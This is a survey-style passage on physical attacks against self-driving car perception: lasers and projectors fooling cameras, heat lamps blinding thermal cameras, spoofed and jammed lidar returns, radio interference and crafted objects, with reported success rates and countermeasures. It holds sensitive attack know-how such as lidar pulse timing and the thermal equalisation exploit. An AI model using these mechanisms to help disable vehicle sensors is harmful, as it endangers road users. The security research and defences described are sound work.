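PercepGuard, a defence that Yanmao Man and colleagues published in 2023, checks whether an object moves in a way that fits its label. If a detector labels something a person but its bounding box grows and shifts like an oncoming car's, the system raises an alarm. Man and colleagues tested it against attackers who knew about the check and reported that it caught 99% of attacks and raised false alarms in 5% of normal cases. On a busy road, that rate would mean frequent warnings about ordinary traffic. The check also needs a tracked object, so it cannot find a car that camouflage has hidden from the detector from the start.

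## Projected light, heat and sound that corrupt the camera image

With light, heat or sound, an attacker can target one vehicle and leave nothing at the scene, whereas a sticker on a sign affects every car that passes and stays behind as evidence. Many of these attacks also act on the camera itself, so the image is wrong before any neural network receives it.

### From the lens to the finished frame

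A camera lens focuses light from the scene onto a sensor, a grid of light-sensitive pixels. Silicon sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see, so most colour cameras have a filter that blocks it. Some cameras omit the filter to improve night vision. Most sensors use a rolling shutter, which exposes the image row by row, with each row starting slightly later than the one above.

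A single exposure rarely suits a whole road scene. An exposure long enough to show a pedestrian in shadow turns oncoming headlights into white patches. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image. Some cameras also stabilise the picture by measuring shaking with a motion sensor and shifting the lens or the image to compensate.

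Researchers have attacked every one of these steps. Projected pictures are a simpler case, because the camera records them correctly.

### Pictures and patterns made of light

In 2020 Ben Nassi and colleagues tested phantom attacks on a Tesla Model X and on the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance camera. The Tesla braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road. It also stopped in the middle of a road when a stop sign appeared for a split second in a digital billboard advertisement. Both products are now several generations old.

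A projector can also hide a real object. In 2021, Giulio Lovisotto and colleagues published SLAP (Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations), an attack in which they projected an optimised pattern onto a stop sign. In dim conditions, the networks they tested misread or missed the sign up to 99% of the time, over various distances and angles. A projector can only add light, so the pattern fades as the surroundings get brighter.

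Some variants use existing light. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the classifier classified it as 80 km/h. In another, patches on a sign reflected a car's headlights back at the car, so the pattern appeared at night and was inconspicuous by day.

### Lasers, infrared and the rolling shutter

Suppose a sensor has 1,000 rows and starts a new one every 20 microseconds, taking 20 milliseconds per frame. If each row's exposure is very short, a lamp that is on for 2 milliseconds brightens about 100 rows, which form a bright band across a tenth of the image's height. When the lamp flickers fast enough, people see steady light while the camera records stripes. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021) used such stripes to make a classifier of everyday photographs give an answer they chose, in up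 to 84% of attempts. A later attack, GhostStripe, applied the idea to traffic signs.

In 2022, Chen Yan and colleagues aimed a laser at a camera to lay a coloured stripe over a traffic light in the image. They made recognition systems classify green as red in up to 86.25% of cases, but the more dangerous error, classifying red as green, occurred in at most 30%. The attack worked on a moving vehicle from more than 40 metres away.

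*On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* (2024) describes pointing a laser at the traffic light, which avoids having to aim at a moving lens. Reflectors inside the housing scattered the beam, and in the camera image it looked like a genuine signal.

*Invisible Reflections*, also from 2024, exploits cameras that have no infrared filter. An infrared laser shines a patch of light onto a sign, and the camera detects the patch but drivers cannot see it. The attack caused misclassification in up to 100% of indoor tests with a stationary camera and at least 80.5% of outdoor tests from a moving vehicle.

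### Pulsed light and merged exposures

HDR merging relies on the lighting staying constant while the camera takes its exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke that assumption with FLASH, an attack that points a rapidly pulsing lamp at the camera. The attacker does not need to know when each exposure starts. A long exposure generally catches more pulses than a short one, so the two give conflicting measurements of the scene's brightness.

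A pulse of light can make a picture darker when a camera merges a long exposure with a short one. Suppose a road at night adds 5 units of brightness per millisecond to a pixel that can hold at most 255. A 16-millisecond exposure records 80 and a 1-millisecond exposure records 5, which agree once the software adjusts for exposure length. A pulse that adds 200 units during only the long exposure pushes the pixel to its limit. Software that discards pixels at the limit then has only the short exposure, which contains almost no light. Camera makers keep their merging methods secret, so the cameras in the study may not have failed in exactly this way.

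Domeke and colleagues compared FLASH with a steady light of the same measured brightness and with a lamp flashing at random frequencies. They tested indoors, with the lamp 2 metres from each camera. On a Wyze security camera, the steady light raised the median brightness from 11.2 to 68.2, whereas FLASH lowered it to 9.0. A third of the Wyze frames were at least 80% darker under FLASH than under the steady light, as were half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro. Images from two other cameras mostly became brighter.

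Merging does not explain the whole effect. One camera in the study used single exposures, and 27% of its frames still lost at least half their brightness. But its frames rarely went almost black, unlike those from the iPhone and the Wyze.

The test closest to driving used a comma 3X, a device that runs openpilot, in a parked car with the lamp 3 metres straight ahead. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. Before the attack, openpilot's screen showed a red, blocked path when an object was in front of the car, but during the attack it showed no path. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, and the pedestrian stood out more from the background. Domeke and colleagues did not record what openpilot detected or planned, so the test does not establish that a moving car would miss an obstacle.

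The attack weakens severely with distance and ambient light. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from 60.6 units at 2 metres to 12.6 at 8 metres. Ambient light of 27 lux, about the level of a brightly lit street at night, cut the median change from 60.4 to 6.1. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 0.7 seconds.

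### Sound and image stabilisation

The motion sensor behind image stabilisation contains a tiny vibrating structure, and sound at the right pitch can shake it. The camera then corrects for movement that never happened and blurs a steady picture. Xiaoyu Ji and colleagues showed in 2021 that this blur can hide objects from a detector, create false ones or change their labels. In tests with a smartphone in a moving vehicle, hiding objects worked nearly every time, but creating them or changing their labels worked less than half the time, because producing the shape of a particular object takes much more control than removing detail. The attack only affects cameras with stabilisation, and its range is limited because sound weakens quickly with distance.

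### Heat sources and thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so it can show a pedestrian in complete darkness. Companies including Zoox and Nuro have added thermal cameras to their vehicles. Early attacks changed the pedestrian's appearance. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) cites one in which a board of small bulbs lowered a detector's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5% in recorded video.

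In 2026 Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, in *The Heat is On*, attacked the camera's own processing with an ordinary heat lamp. A thermal sensor distinguishes thousands of heat levels, but the image that reaches the detector has only 256 shades. The usual conversion, plateau equalisation, gives more shades to the parts of the range that need contrast. When temperatures in the scene vary widely, it reduces to a straight-line scale:

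$$I_{\text{eq}} = \alpha\,\frac{I - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}\cdot 255.$$

$I$ is a pixel's raw reading, $I_{\min}$ and $I_{\max}$ are the coldest and hottest readings in view, and $\alpha$ is a constant, 0.83 for one of the cameras. Suppose the coldest reading is 6,500, a pedestrian's is 7,300 and the hottest is 7,500. The pedestrian then appears in a bright shade, 169. A lamp that raises the hottest reading to 14,500 reduces the pedestrian's shade to 21, close to black. The lamp can be anywhere in the picture, because the scale applies to the whole image.

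Bhupathiraju and colleagues drove a car at 40 kilometres an hour towards a pedestrian standing beside the lamp, starting 50 metres away. The three detectors missed the pedestrian every time with images from one camera, and between 43% and 78% of the time with images from the least affected camera. Unlike FLASH, the attack worked as well by day as by night in the stationary tests. In at least the night tests, however, the researchers had set one camera to use the straight-line scale. The miss rates are therefore for cases where that scale applies. In a public set of driving images, between 19% and 32% of scenes would trigger it, depending on the setting.

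Adding an ordinary camera helped only partly. In tests on dataset images, a simulated lamp altered the thermal images but not the visible-light ones. For one network that combined the two, average precision for pedestrians fell by 0.80 from a starting value of at least 0.94. For a second network, it fell by 0.31.

The lamp can also create a false pedestrian that outlasts it. Thermal sensors drift as they warm up, so every few minutes the camera recalculates a correction for each pixel from a running average,

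$$I_t = \omega\, I_{\text{new}} + (1-\omega)\, I_{t-1},$$

where $I_t$ is the updated average, $I_{\text{new}}$ the latest reading and $\omega$ the weight of that reading. With the measured weight of about 0.2, the average moves 89% of the way to a new value in ten updates. If a lamp masked to look like a person is in view before the correction, the camera treats its heat as drift. After the lamp has gone, the camera keeps subtracting that heat, which leaves a dark human shape in the image until the next correction. On a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, this shape registered as a pedestrian in at least 91.8% of images from one camera and 55.1% from another. To produce it, the researchers held the lamp half a metre from two of the cameras and 3 metres from the third. An attacker might manage that while a car waits at a traffic light, but hardly without someone noticing.

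Heat from a lamp can reflect inside a thermal camera's lens and form a ghost image on the opposite side of the picture. For a lamp at $(x_s, y_s)$ and an optical centre at $(x_o, y_o)$, the ghost appears at $(2x_o - x_s,\ 2y_o - y_s)$. Thermal lenses preserve the lamp's shape, so a person-shaped lamp produces a person-shaped ghost. When the camera was stationary, the three detectors identified the ghost as a person in 61% to 100% of images. When the camera moved at only 2.5 kilometres an hour, two of them did so less than 30% of the time.

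### Tape and scratches on the optics

An attacker who can touch the car can alter the camera lens. In 2019 *Adversarial camera stickers* described a mostly transparent lens sticker with dots so out of focus that they appear as soft blotches across the whole image. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* describes lens scratches that turn a bright light into a streak, which distorts depth estimates.

Researchers in Munich extended this kind of attack to lidar in 2026. Their "Perspective-Shift Attack", described in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026), covers a camera or lidar sensor with a particular tape. The name suggests that objects seem to move rather than disappear. Even a small shift could matter. If a film bent light by one degree, a van 30 metres away would appear about half a metre to one side. Laskov gives no success rates, so it is hard to judge how large the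 shift is or how reliably it misleads a vehicle.

### Comparison with printed patterns

| Attack | Timing | Traces | Range shown in tests | Aiming | Ambient light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern | Always on | Stays at the scene | About 12 m for the stop-sign stickers | None after placement | Needs enough light to be visible |
| Projected image | Switchable | None | Varies with the projector | At a road or sign | Works best in dim light |
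| Laser | Switchable | None | Over 40 m at a camera | Precise | Sunlight competes with it |
| Pulsed light | Switchable | None | A few metres | Almost straight at the lens | Works mainly in the dark |
| Heat lamp (hiding) | Switchable | None | 50 m | Anywhere in view | Works by day and night |
| Tape on a sensor | Always on | Stays on the car | Needs contact | None after placement | Depends on the sensor |

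To control the timing, the attacker must have equipment in place when the target arrives, and several of the attacks require keeping a beam on a small lens in a moving car. Early laser attacks needed constant adjustment, according to *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), which presents a real-time defence. Lighting a fixed sign or traffic light is easier. The heat lamp's hiding attack is also easier, but few vehicles depend on the thermal cameras it targets.

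### Countermeasures and their test results

An infrared filter blocks the light used in the *Invisible Reflections* attack, but it somewhat worsens night vision and has no effect on visible lasers or projectors. For cameras without a filter, a detector based on how infrared laser light reflects caught 96% of attacks in the same study. A certified patch defence certified a wrong answer in at least 33.5% of cases, which is possible because its proof covers only patches up to a given size.

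Software defenses have had some success against projector attacks. Nassi and colleagues trained four small networks to assess an object's light, surface, context and depth. In their own tests, the combined networks separated phantoms from real objects almost perfectly. Adversarial training reduced SLAP's effectiveness by up to 80%.

To defend against FLASH, Domeke and colleagues tested a filter that compares the exposures before merging and discards one that is abnormally bright. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median error in brightness fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. The test was easy because the light always corrupted only the long exposure. The prototype also added 109 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for a camera that takes 20 images a second. The researchers also proposed randomising the start of each exposure,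 which could stop the pulses from overlapping the exposures in a regular way, but they did not test this.

For thermal cameras, Bhupathiraju and colleagues changed the conversion to ignore sudden spikes of heat. With the lamp in view, a detector then found at least 96% of pedestrians. They also stopped the drift correction from following a pixel that keeps getting hotter, and darkened the spot where a ghost would form, which removed every ghost in their test. These rules fit the lamp used in the experiments, and an attacker who knew the thresholds could try to stay below them. A lens hood also reduces ghosts, but it narrows the camera's view.

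Cars can detect that dirt or ice has blocked a camera, typically because part of the image has lost its detail. This kind of check could easily miss clear tape that shifts the scene, because the tape leaves most of the detail in place. Laskov mentions no test of such a check. Comparing the positions of fixed landmarks with a map, or with another sensor's measurements, would be more likely to reveal the shift.

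## False laser returns and specially shaped objects against lidar

Camouflage paint and projected pictures have little effect on lidar because they do not change an object's shape. However, a basic receiver cannot distinguish a reflection of the lidar's own pulse from a pulse sent by another laser. An attacker with a laser can therefore add points to the point cloud or displace real ones. Researchers have also disturbed a lidar's circuits with radio waves and designed objects that the lidar measures correctly but the neural network misinterprets.

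### Timing and aim

A lidar computes distance as $r = ct/2$, so an echo after 100 nanoseconds produces a point 15 metres away, and a 10-nanosecond error moves that point by 1.5 metres. After each pulse, the receiver stays open for a short time. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which presents a chip designed to resist spoofing, explains that any light arriving in this window can be mistaken for an echo.

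Most early studies attacked the Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating lidar that fires 16 lasers in a fixed sequence. It records returns for about 667 nanoseconds after each pulse, long enough for an echo from 100 metres to arrive. It assigns each return to the laser that just fired and the direction the head was pointing, so the timing of a false pulse determines the false point's entire position. Delaying the pulse by a few nanoseconds changes the point's distance, delaying it until another laser fires changes its height, and delaying it until the head turns moves it sideways.

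Jonathan Petit and colleagues created the first false points in 2015 by replaying a lidar's own pulses. Replayed light can only produce points farther away than the attacker, because it has already travelled to the attacker and must travel back. To place a point closer to the car, the attacker must predict when the lidar will fire. For example, to create a false point 6 metres from the lidar, the false pulse has to arrive 40 nanoseconds after the lidar fires. If the attacker is 30 metres away, the pulse takes 100 nanoseconds to reach the lidar, so the attacker has to send it 60 nanoseconds before the lidar fires. This works only if the lidar follows a predictable schedule. In a synchronised attack, the attacker detects some of the lidar's pulses, works out where the lidar is in its firing sequence and times the false pulses accordingly.

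The light also has to reach a small receiver on the roof of a moving vehicle. From 100 metres away, an aiming error of one degree puts the beam 1.7 metres off target.

### Phantom vehicles from a few dozen points

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, detect a nonexistent obstacle just ahead of the car. In the laboratory, they could inject about 100 false points into a VLP-16 lidar, 60 of them reliably, within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. They tried the points at 100 different angles and in 100 random shapes, but the points alone never made Apollo report an obstacle.

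The researchers then treated the false points as an adversarial example, using white-box access to Apollo to search for the position and height of the points that would most increase its obstacle score. A standard optimiser kept getting stuck because moving the points slightly made the score jump up and down. Starting the search from many positions solved much of this problem, and with 60 points the attack succeeded about 75% of the time.

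The way Apollo prepares lidar data helped the attack. The software converts the point cloud into a grid viewed from above and keeps only summary figures for each cell, such as the average height, so it can confuse points on the road surface with points on an object. In one case, the attackers added 20 points and Apollo reported an obstacle made of 283 points, most of which were real reflections from the ground.

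Cao and colleagues tested the attack in simulation, not on the road. They added the points to recordings from Californian streets, made with a different lidar that has 64 lasers, and fed the altered data to Apollo's simulator. The simulated car went from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second, a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage. The simulator moves the car exactly as the software plans, without modelling the vehicle's physics, so the test shows only that the software planned to stop.

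It was also unclear why 60 points were enough to pass as a car. A real car a few metres ahead produces around 2,000 points and spans about 15 degrees. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that detectors had learned to accept sparse cars without checking why they were sparse. Detectors have to recognise cars that produce few points because they are far away or because another vehicle blocks the view, but a car 6 metres ahead with nothing in between cannot be that sparse.

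To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from recorded scenes and moved them to an unobstructed position 5 to 8 metres in front of the lidar. All three detectors still reported every car, with almost no change in confidence. The same happened with 100 cars that had been more than 30 metres away. One set of only 38 points fooled all three detectors.

The result led to a black-box attack in which the attacker copies the points of a partly hidden car, or generates them from a 3D model, and needs no access to the detector. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time on each detector. Sun and colleagues could inject up to 200 points into a VLP-16, but most of their tests also added the points to recorded data. Versions of a detector that were better at finding real cars were more vulnerable, which fits the idea that training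 had reinforced the mistake.

### Free space inside and behind a phantom

A solid car blocks laser pulses, whereas a phantom made of a few points leaves most of them to travel on and reflect off whatever is behind it. Sun and colleagues built a defence called CARLO on this difference. For each detected vehicle, it considers all the points in the directions that the vehicle's box covers and calculates

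$$g = \frac{N_{\text{behind}}}{N_{\text{total}}},$$

where $N_{\text{behind}}$ is the number of points behind the box and $N_{\text{total}}$ the number of points in those directions. Suppose the lidar records 2,000 points there. If 60 of them are false and the other 1,940 come from the road and buildings behind the phantom, $g$ is 0.97. A real car might let 100 pulses through its windows, for a value of 0.05.

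CARLO sends borderline cases to a slower check, which divides the box into small cells and measures how much of it is free space that laser pulses passed through. This check takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, but CARLO uses it so rarely that the average is 8.5 milliseconds.

CARLO reduced the average success rate of the attack from around 80% to 5.5%. Only about one alarm in 200 concerned a real vehicle, always at least 40 metres away. An adaptive attack that tried to make the detector draw a smaller box around the phantom also failed. Sun and colleagues then redesigned the detector so that it first processes the scene from the lidar's viewpoint, where a car and the object blocking it appear next to each other. This lowered the success rate to 2.3% but slightly reduced the detector's accuracy. Adversarial training was much less effective. On one detector, it reduced the success rate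 only from 83.6% to 70.1% and made the detector noticeably worse at finding partly hidden cars.

These results assume that an attacker can inject at most 200 points. If an attacker could inject all 2,000 points of a car, few pulses would pass through the phantom, and the free-space check would not detect it.

### Tests of newer lidars

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, showed that such an attacker is possible, but only against one of the nine lidars they tested, the VLP-16. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points into it across more than 80 degrees and arranged them to form a car, a person and written text. They tested nine lidars because most spoofing studies since 2017 had relied on the VLP-16.

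Several newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses. Manufacturers added this to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, but it also prevents an attacker from predicting when the next pulse will fire. If the lidar shifts each pulse by a random amount of up to 200 nanoseconds, a false point meant for 6 metres could land anywhere across a span of 30 metres, so the points meant to form a fake car would scatter.

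Others use pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar appears to send two pulses for each measurement, vary the gap between them and accept only returns with the same gap. The table gives the number of points that Sato and colleagues injected into seven of the sensors.

| Lidar | Relevant feature | Points injected | Attacker can choose the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | Yes |
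| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | No |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | No |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | No |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | No |
| Intel RealSense L515 | Random timing | 321 | No |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | No |

The number of false points is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. The Livox Horizon recorded the most false points, but the attacker could not arrange them. On the VLP-32c, one false pulse reaches two channels at once, so false points come in pairs at the same distance. Lidars differ in how strongly they randomise their timing, and Sato and colleagues warn that weak randomisation still lets some false points through.

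A lidar can also check for an attack by occasionally skipping a pulse, because any light it receives at that moment must come from another source. Cao and colleagues listed this as a possible defence in 2019, along with narrower receivers and better light filters, which would shorten the lidar's range.

### Removing real objects

To hide a real object, an attacker has to displace the points it produces. In 2023 Yulong Cao and colleagues did this by exploiting a filter in many lidars that discards returns from very short distances because they are unreliable. They timed their pulses so that the lidar measured the target at such a short distance and deleted its points. They could remove about 4,000 points, enough to hide a pedestrian. In tests with a moving vehicle, they reported removing 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%, but only at speeds up to 5 km/h and from at most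 10 metres away.

This attack needs synchronisation, so random timing defeats it. It also fails on lidars with no minimum range, such as the XT32. Sato and colleagues therefore developed a cruder method called high-frequency removal. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses at a higher rate than the lidar's own, so that at least one falls into every listening window. When the false pulse is stronger than the real echo, the lidar records a random distance. This scatters a car's points until they no longer form a recognisable shape. The method removed more than 5,000 points from a 10-by-10-metre area, enough to hide five cars.

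Firing the lidar at random times offers no protection against hiding attacks that work without knowing when it fires. This defense is therefore much more effective against phantom attacks than against hiding attacks.

Fingerprinting does resist the flood, but imperfectly. A receiver has to tolerate small errors in the gap between the two pulses, and some of the attacker's many pulses may match it by chance. If $\tau$ is the tolerance and $T$ the time between false pulses, the chance of a match is roughly

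$$P = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{T}\right).$$

When the false pulses are ten times as far apart as the tolerance, about one in ten measurements fails. Sending the pulses faster makes more measurements fail, but it also overheats the attacker's laser and weakens its pulses. In 2025 much of the same team presented a version that floods the lidar only while it scans the target, which lets the attacker's laser cool in between. In a stationary indoor test, this version removed all the target points from one fingerprinted lidar, the Hesai AT128, and 96% from the XT32. The ordinary flood had never removed more than about 20%.

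A longer fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but each extra pulse adds laser power, and eye safety limits how much power a lidar can emit.

### Attacks on a car at 60 km/h

Until 2025 nobody had shown that an attacker could keep a laser on the lidar of a fast car. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that tracks a lidar by the infrared light it emits. On a private road, they drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a pedestrian, who stood beside the lane for safety, and began the attack from about 110 metres. The table compares how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack and how often the attack succeeded at 60 km/h.

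| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: found without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: found without attack | AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |

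With the Livox Horizon, which has random timing but no fingerprinting, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres without an attack, but almost never beyond 20 metres during one. Sato and colleagues chose 20 metres because it is the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. A car at that speed that first detected a pedestrian 20 metres away could not stop in time.

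The evidence that the attack works on the fingerprinted AT128 is weaker. At 20 to 30 metres, its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time without an attack, so a 50% success rate shows no clear effect. The attack clearly worked only at longer distances. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline at shorter distances to their device, which sometimes failed to detect the lidar's light and so did not fire. A stationary outdoor test gives better evidence that the attack can defeat fingerprinting, because it hid a car from an XT32 12 metres away in 98% of cases over 15 seconds.

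The team also tested phantoms at 60 km/h, using the older VLP-32c. They injected a wall of about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from it. A wall suits this sensor because both points in a pair can be at the same distance. In slower tests, a small automated vehicle travelling at 15 km/h stopped for a phantom wall. At 5 km/h, it drove into an inflatable car during a hiding attack.

The attack device cost about $2,300, although the researchers also used more than $11,000 worth of general equipment. They tested it on a straight, flat road and knew the lidar's height in advance. They did not test a commercial robotaxi, whose lidar may have other defences. Extra lidars on the roof may help less than expected, because overlapping lidars can interfere with each other and so often only one covers a given area.

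### Recognising an attack

A flood of false returns is easy to notice because its points lie at random distances instead of forming the surfaces and edges of a real street. Sato and colleagues suggest measuring this disorder and having the vehicle slow down when it is too high. The vehicle still would not know what was in the affected area, but it would no longer treat that area as empty road.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) proposes recovering the lost points from the full waveform, a record of all the light that reached the receiver over time. An ordinary lidar reduces this record to one or a few distances and can lose the true one. The waveform may still contain the real echo among the false pulses, and a neural network can try to find it. The secure chip introduced above tries to prevent the loss by choosing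 new random parameters for each pulse. Its designers assume that an attacker may know how the defence works but cannot predict those parameters.

Checks across successive frames are more useful against phantoms. Even on the VLP-16, Sato and colleagues could not keep a false point from shifting by about 35 centimetres between frames. At ten frames a second, a phantom meant to look parked would seem to jump around at 3.5 metres per second. In 2021 Chengzeng You and colleagues tested a defence that uses each object's earlier motion to predict where it should be, and reported that it detected more than 98% of spoofing attacks.

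An attacker could respond by making the phantom move plausibly. Zhang and colleagues consider a moving phantom at medium distance more feasible than one within 5 metres, because it can cause the prediction software to forecast a collision. The attacker then has to keep the phantom consistent over many frames, which random timing makes very hard.

If the tracker has already followed a pedestrian for a second, a sudden disappearance may indicate a hiding attack. If the attack starts before the pedestrian comes into range, there is no earlier track to compare, so the software would have to detect that the road surface in that direction is also missing from the lidar data.

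### Attacks on the vehicle's position

Some vehicles also use lidar to find their own position by matching the point cloud to a map or to earlier scans, and false points can distort the match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduced a score for how vulnerable this matching is to spoofing. A vehicle in a plain corridor, for example, is vulnerable because it has few features to correct a false match. The paper also demonstrated an attack that misled a real robot's position estimate during a long journey.

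*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) injects points that change over time, so the attack no longer depends on the surroundings. But the attacker must know the lidar's scanning pattern, and the paper recommends lidars with random timing as a defence. As with phantom vehicles, older sensors are much more vulnerable than newer ones.

### Electromagnetic interference

Strong radio waves can also make a lidar produce false points, even when no false light reaches it. The lidar's light detector generates a very small electrical signal, which an amplifier enlarges before the circuit measures its timing. Wires and circuit tracks can act as antennas, so a strong radio wave can add a voltage to that signal. If the voltage crosses the detection threshold, the circuit registers an echo.

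*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) showed that interference can affect three parts of a lidar. It can create false returns in the receiving circuit or hide real ones. It can also affect the sensors that monitor the device's condition, such as its temperature, and a false reading could make the lidar shut down. Interference with the parts that steer the beam could make the lidar assign a correct distance to the wrong direction. In tests on five commercial lidars, Jin and colleagues added and removed points and switched a device off.

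The disturbance enters after the light has become an electrical signal, so optical filters don't help. Metal shielding and electrical filters address the cause more directly. The lidars were vulnerable even though such products undergo strict electromagnetic compatibility tests, which mainly check that they tolerate ordinary interference. Radio fields weaken with distance, and metal parts of the vehicle may block them, so laboratory success on a bare sensor would be weak evidence that an attack works from the roadside. However, Jin and colleagues also tested feasibility with moving vehicles.

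### Crafted shapes and ordinary objects

An adversarial object needs no transmitter at all. In 2020 James Tu and colleagues designed a shape that, when placed on the roof of a car, made lidar detectors miss the whole car. They represented the object as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, and adjusted its corners. In simplified form, they solved

$$\min_{V}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\,\text{score}\big(P_s \cup R(V)\big)\Big].$$

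$V$ is the set of corner positions, $P_s$ is the point cloud of a scene $s$, and $R(V)$ is the set of points that a lidar would record from the object. The score is the detector's confidence that the car is there. Averaging over many scenes produces a single shape that works on different cars, as expectation over transformation (EOT) produces a sticker that works from different angles. The object hid the car in about 80% of cases, but the researchers calculated its reflections and added them to recorded scenes instead of scanning a physical object.

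A few extra points above the roof pushed the detection score below the threshold, even though the car's own points remained almost unchanged. The detectors therefore did not rely only on finding a car-shaped group of points.

Yi Zhu and colleagues found in 2021 that an object's shape may not matter. They searched for the positions around a car where extra lidar points would most disrupt the perception system, then placed ordinary reflective objects there. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in their main experiments, and they used two commercial drones as the objects in a real-world demonstration. An attacker using drones wouldn't need to manufacture an unusual shape, but it would be difficult to keep the drones in the right positions around a moving car.

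A lidar may not capture the exact shape of a manufactured object because it measures only at separate points. If it measures every 0.2 degrees, the points are 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 14 centimetres apart at 40 metres. The lidar can miss a small ridge entirely, and a slight movement of the car changes which parts of the object the pulses hit. *AE-Morpher*, presented in 2024, reconstructs the object's surface to make its effect more robust to these problems in the physical world.

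Hiding a car is also harder at close range because the number of lidar points on its surface grows with the inverse square of the distance. A car that produces 100 points at 40 metres produces about 1,600 at 10 metres, so the object on the roof has to outweigh far more evidence of the car's sides and rear. The view of the object also changes faster as the lidar approaches. An attack that works at 40 metres may therefore fail at 10, although at 60 km/h, detecting the car at that distance could be too late to brake.

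Training on scenes with odd objects can make a detector more resistant, and Tu and colleagues tried this in a small study. A simpler safeguard is to group nearby points into obstacles without classifying them. An adversarial object and the car beneath it are both solid, so this method would still detect an obstacle. It does not protect against a flood of false pulses, which removes the points. The vehicle that hit the inflatable car in the test by Sato and colleagues used this method. Some crafted objects also fool cameras, which matters for vehicles that compare camera and lidar data.

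## Attacks on systems that combine camera and lidar

Paint does not change the shape that a lidar measures, and false laser points do not appear in a camera image, so a vehicle that compares the two sensors can reject many errors that would fool either one alone. Researchers often recommend sensor fusion as a defence for this reason, but Khan and colleagues point out that they often do so without testing it. An attacker can still succeed by fooling every sensor with one object, corrupting the sensor that the fusion software relies on most, or making false signals match another sensor's data.

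### Why the sensors need to fail independently

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured how much protection fusion gives. They copied lidar points from partly hidden cars, added up to 200 of these points to recorded scenes and left the camera images unchanged. In earlier work, fake cars made this way had fooled lidar-only detectors more than 80% of the time. Against three widely used fusion networks, they generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, because the image showed no car where the points were. A fourth network, EPNet, remained vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

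This protection depends on the sensors failing at different times. Suppose a vehicle brakes if either sensor detects an obstacle, so it fails only when both miss. If the camera misses with probability $p_C$ and the lidar with probability $p_L$, both miss with probability

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_C\,p_L + \rho\sqrt{p_C(1-p_C)\,p_L(1-p_L)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With a miss rate of 10% for each sensor, independent misses coincide in 1% of cases. A correlation of 0.5 adds $0.5\times0.09$, which raises the figure to 5.5%. Neither sensor has become less accurate, but when the camera misses an obstacle, the lidar now misses it 55% of the time instead of 10%.

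Camera and lidar misses can be correlated even if neither sensor affects the other. For example, each sensor might miss 5% of objects in ordinary scenes and 55% in difficult ones, such as heavy fog. If one scene in ten is difficult, each sensor misses 10% of objects overall. But both miss the same object about 3.3% of the time, more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. An attacker can deliberately create a difficult scene by designing one object to fool both sensors.

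### A traffic cone that both sensors miss

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked both sensors by changing an object's shape, which affects the lidar points as well as the outline and shading in the camera image. They moved the surface points of a digital model of a one-metre-high traffic cone by no more than 2 centimetres along each axis, using an optimiser with white-box access to both detectors to search for a shape that neither would recognise. The 105 people they surveyed generally found the result no more suspicious than a normal cone.

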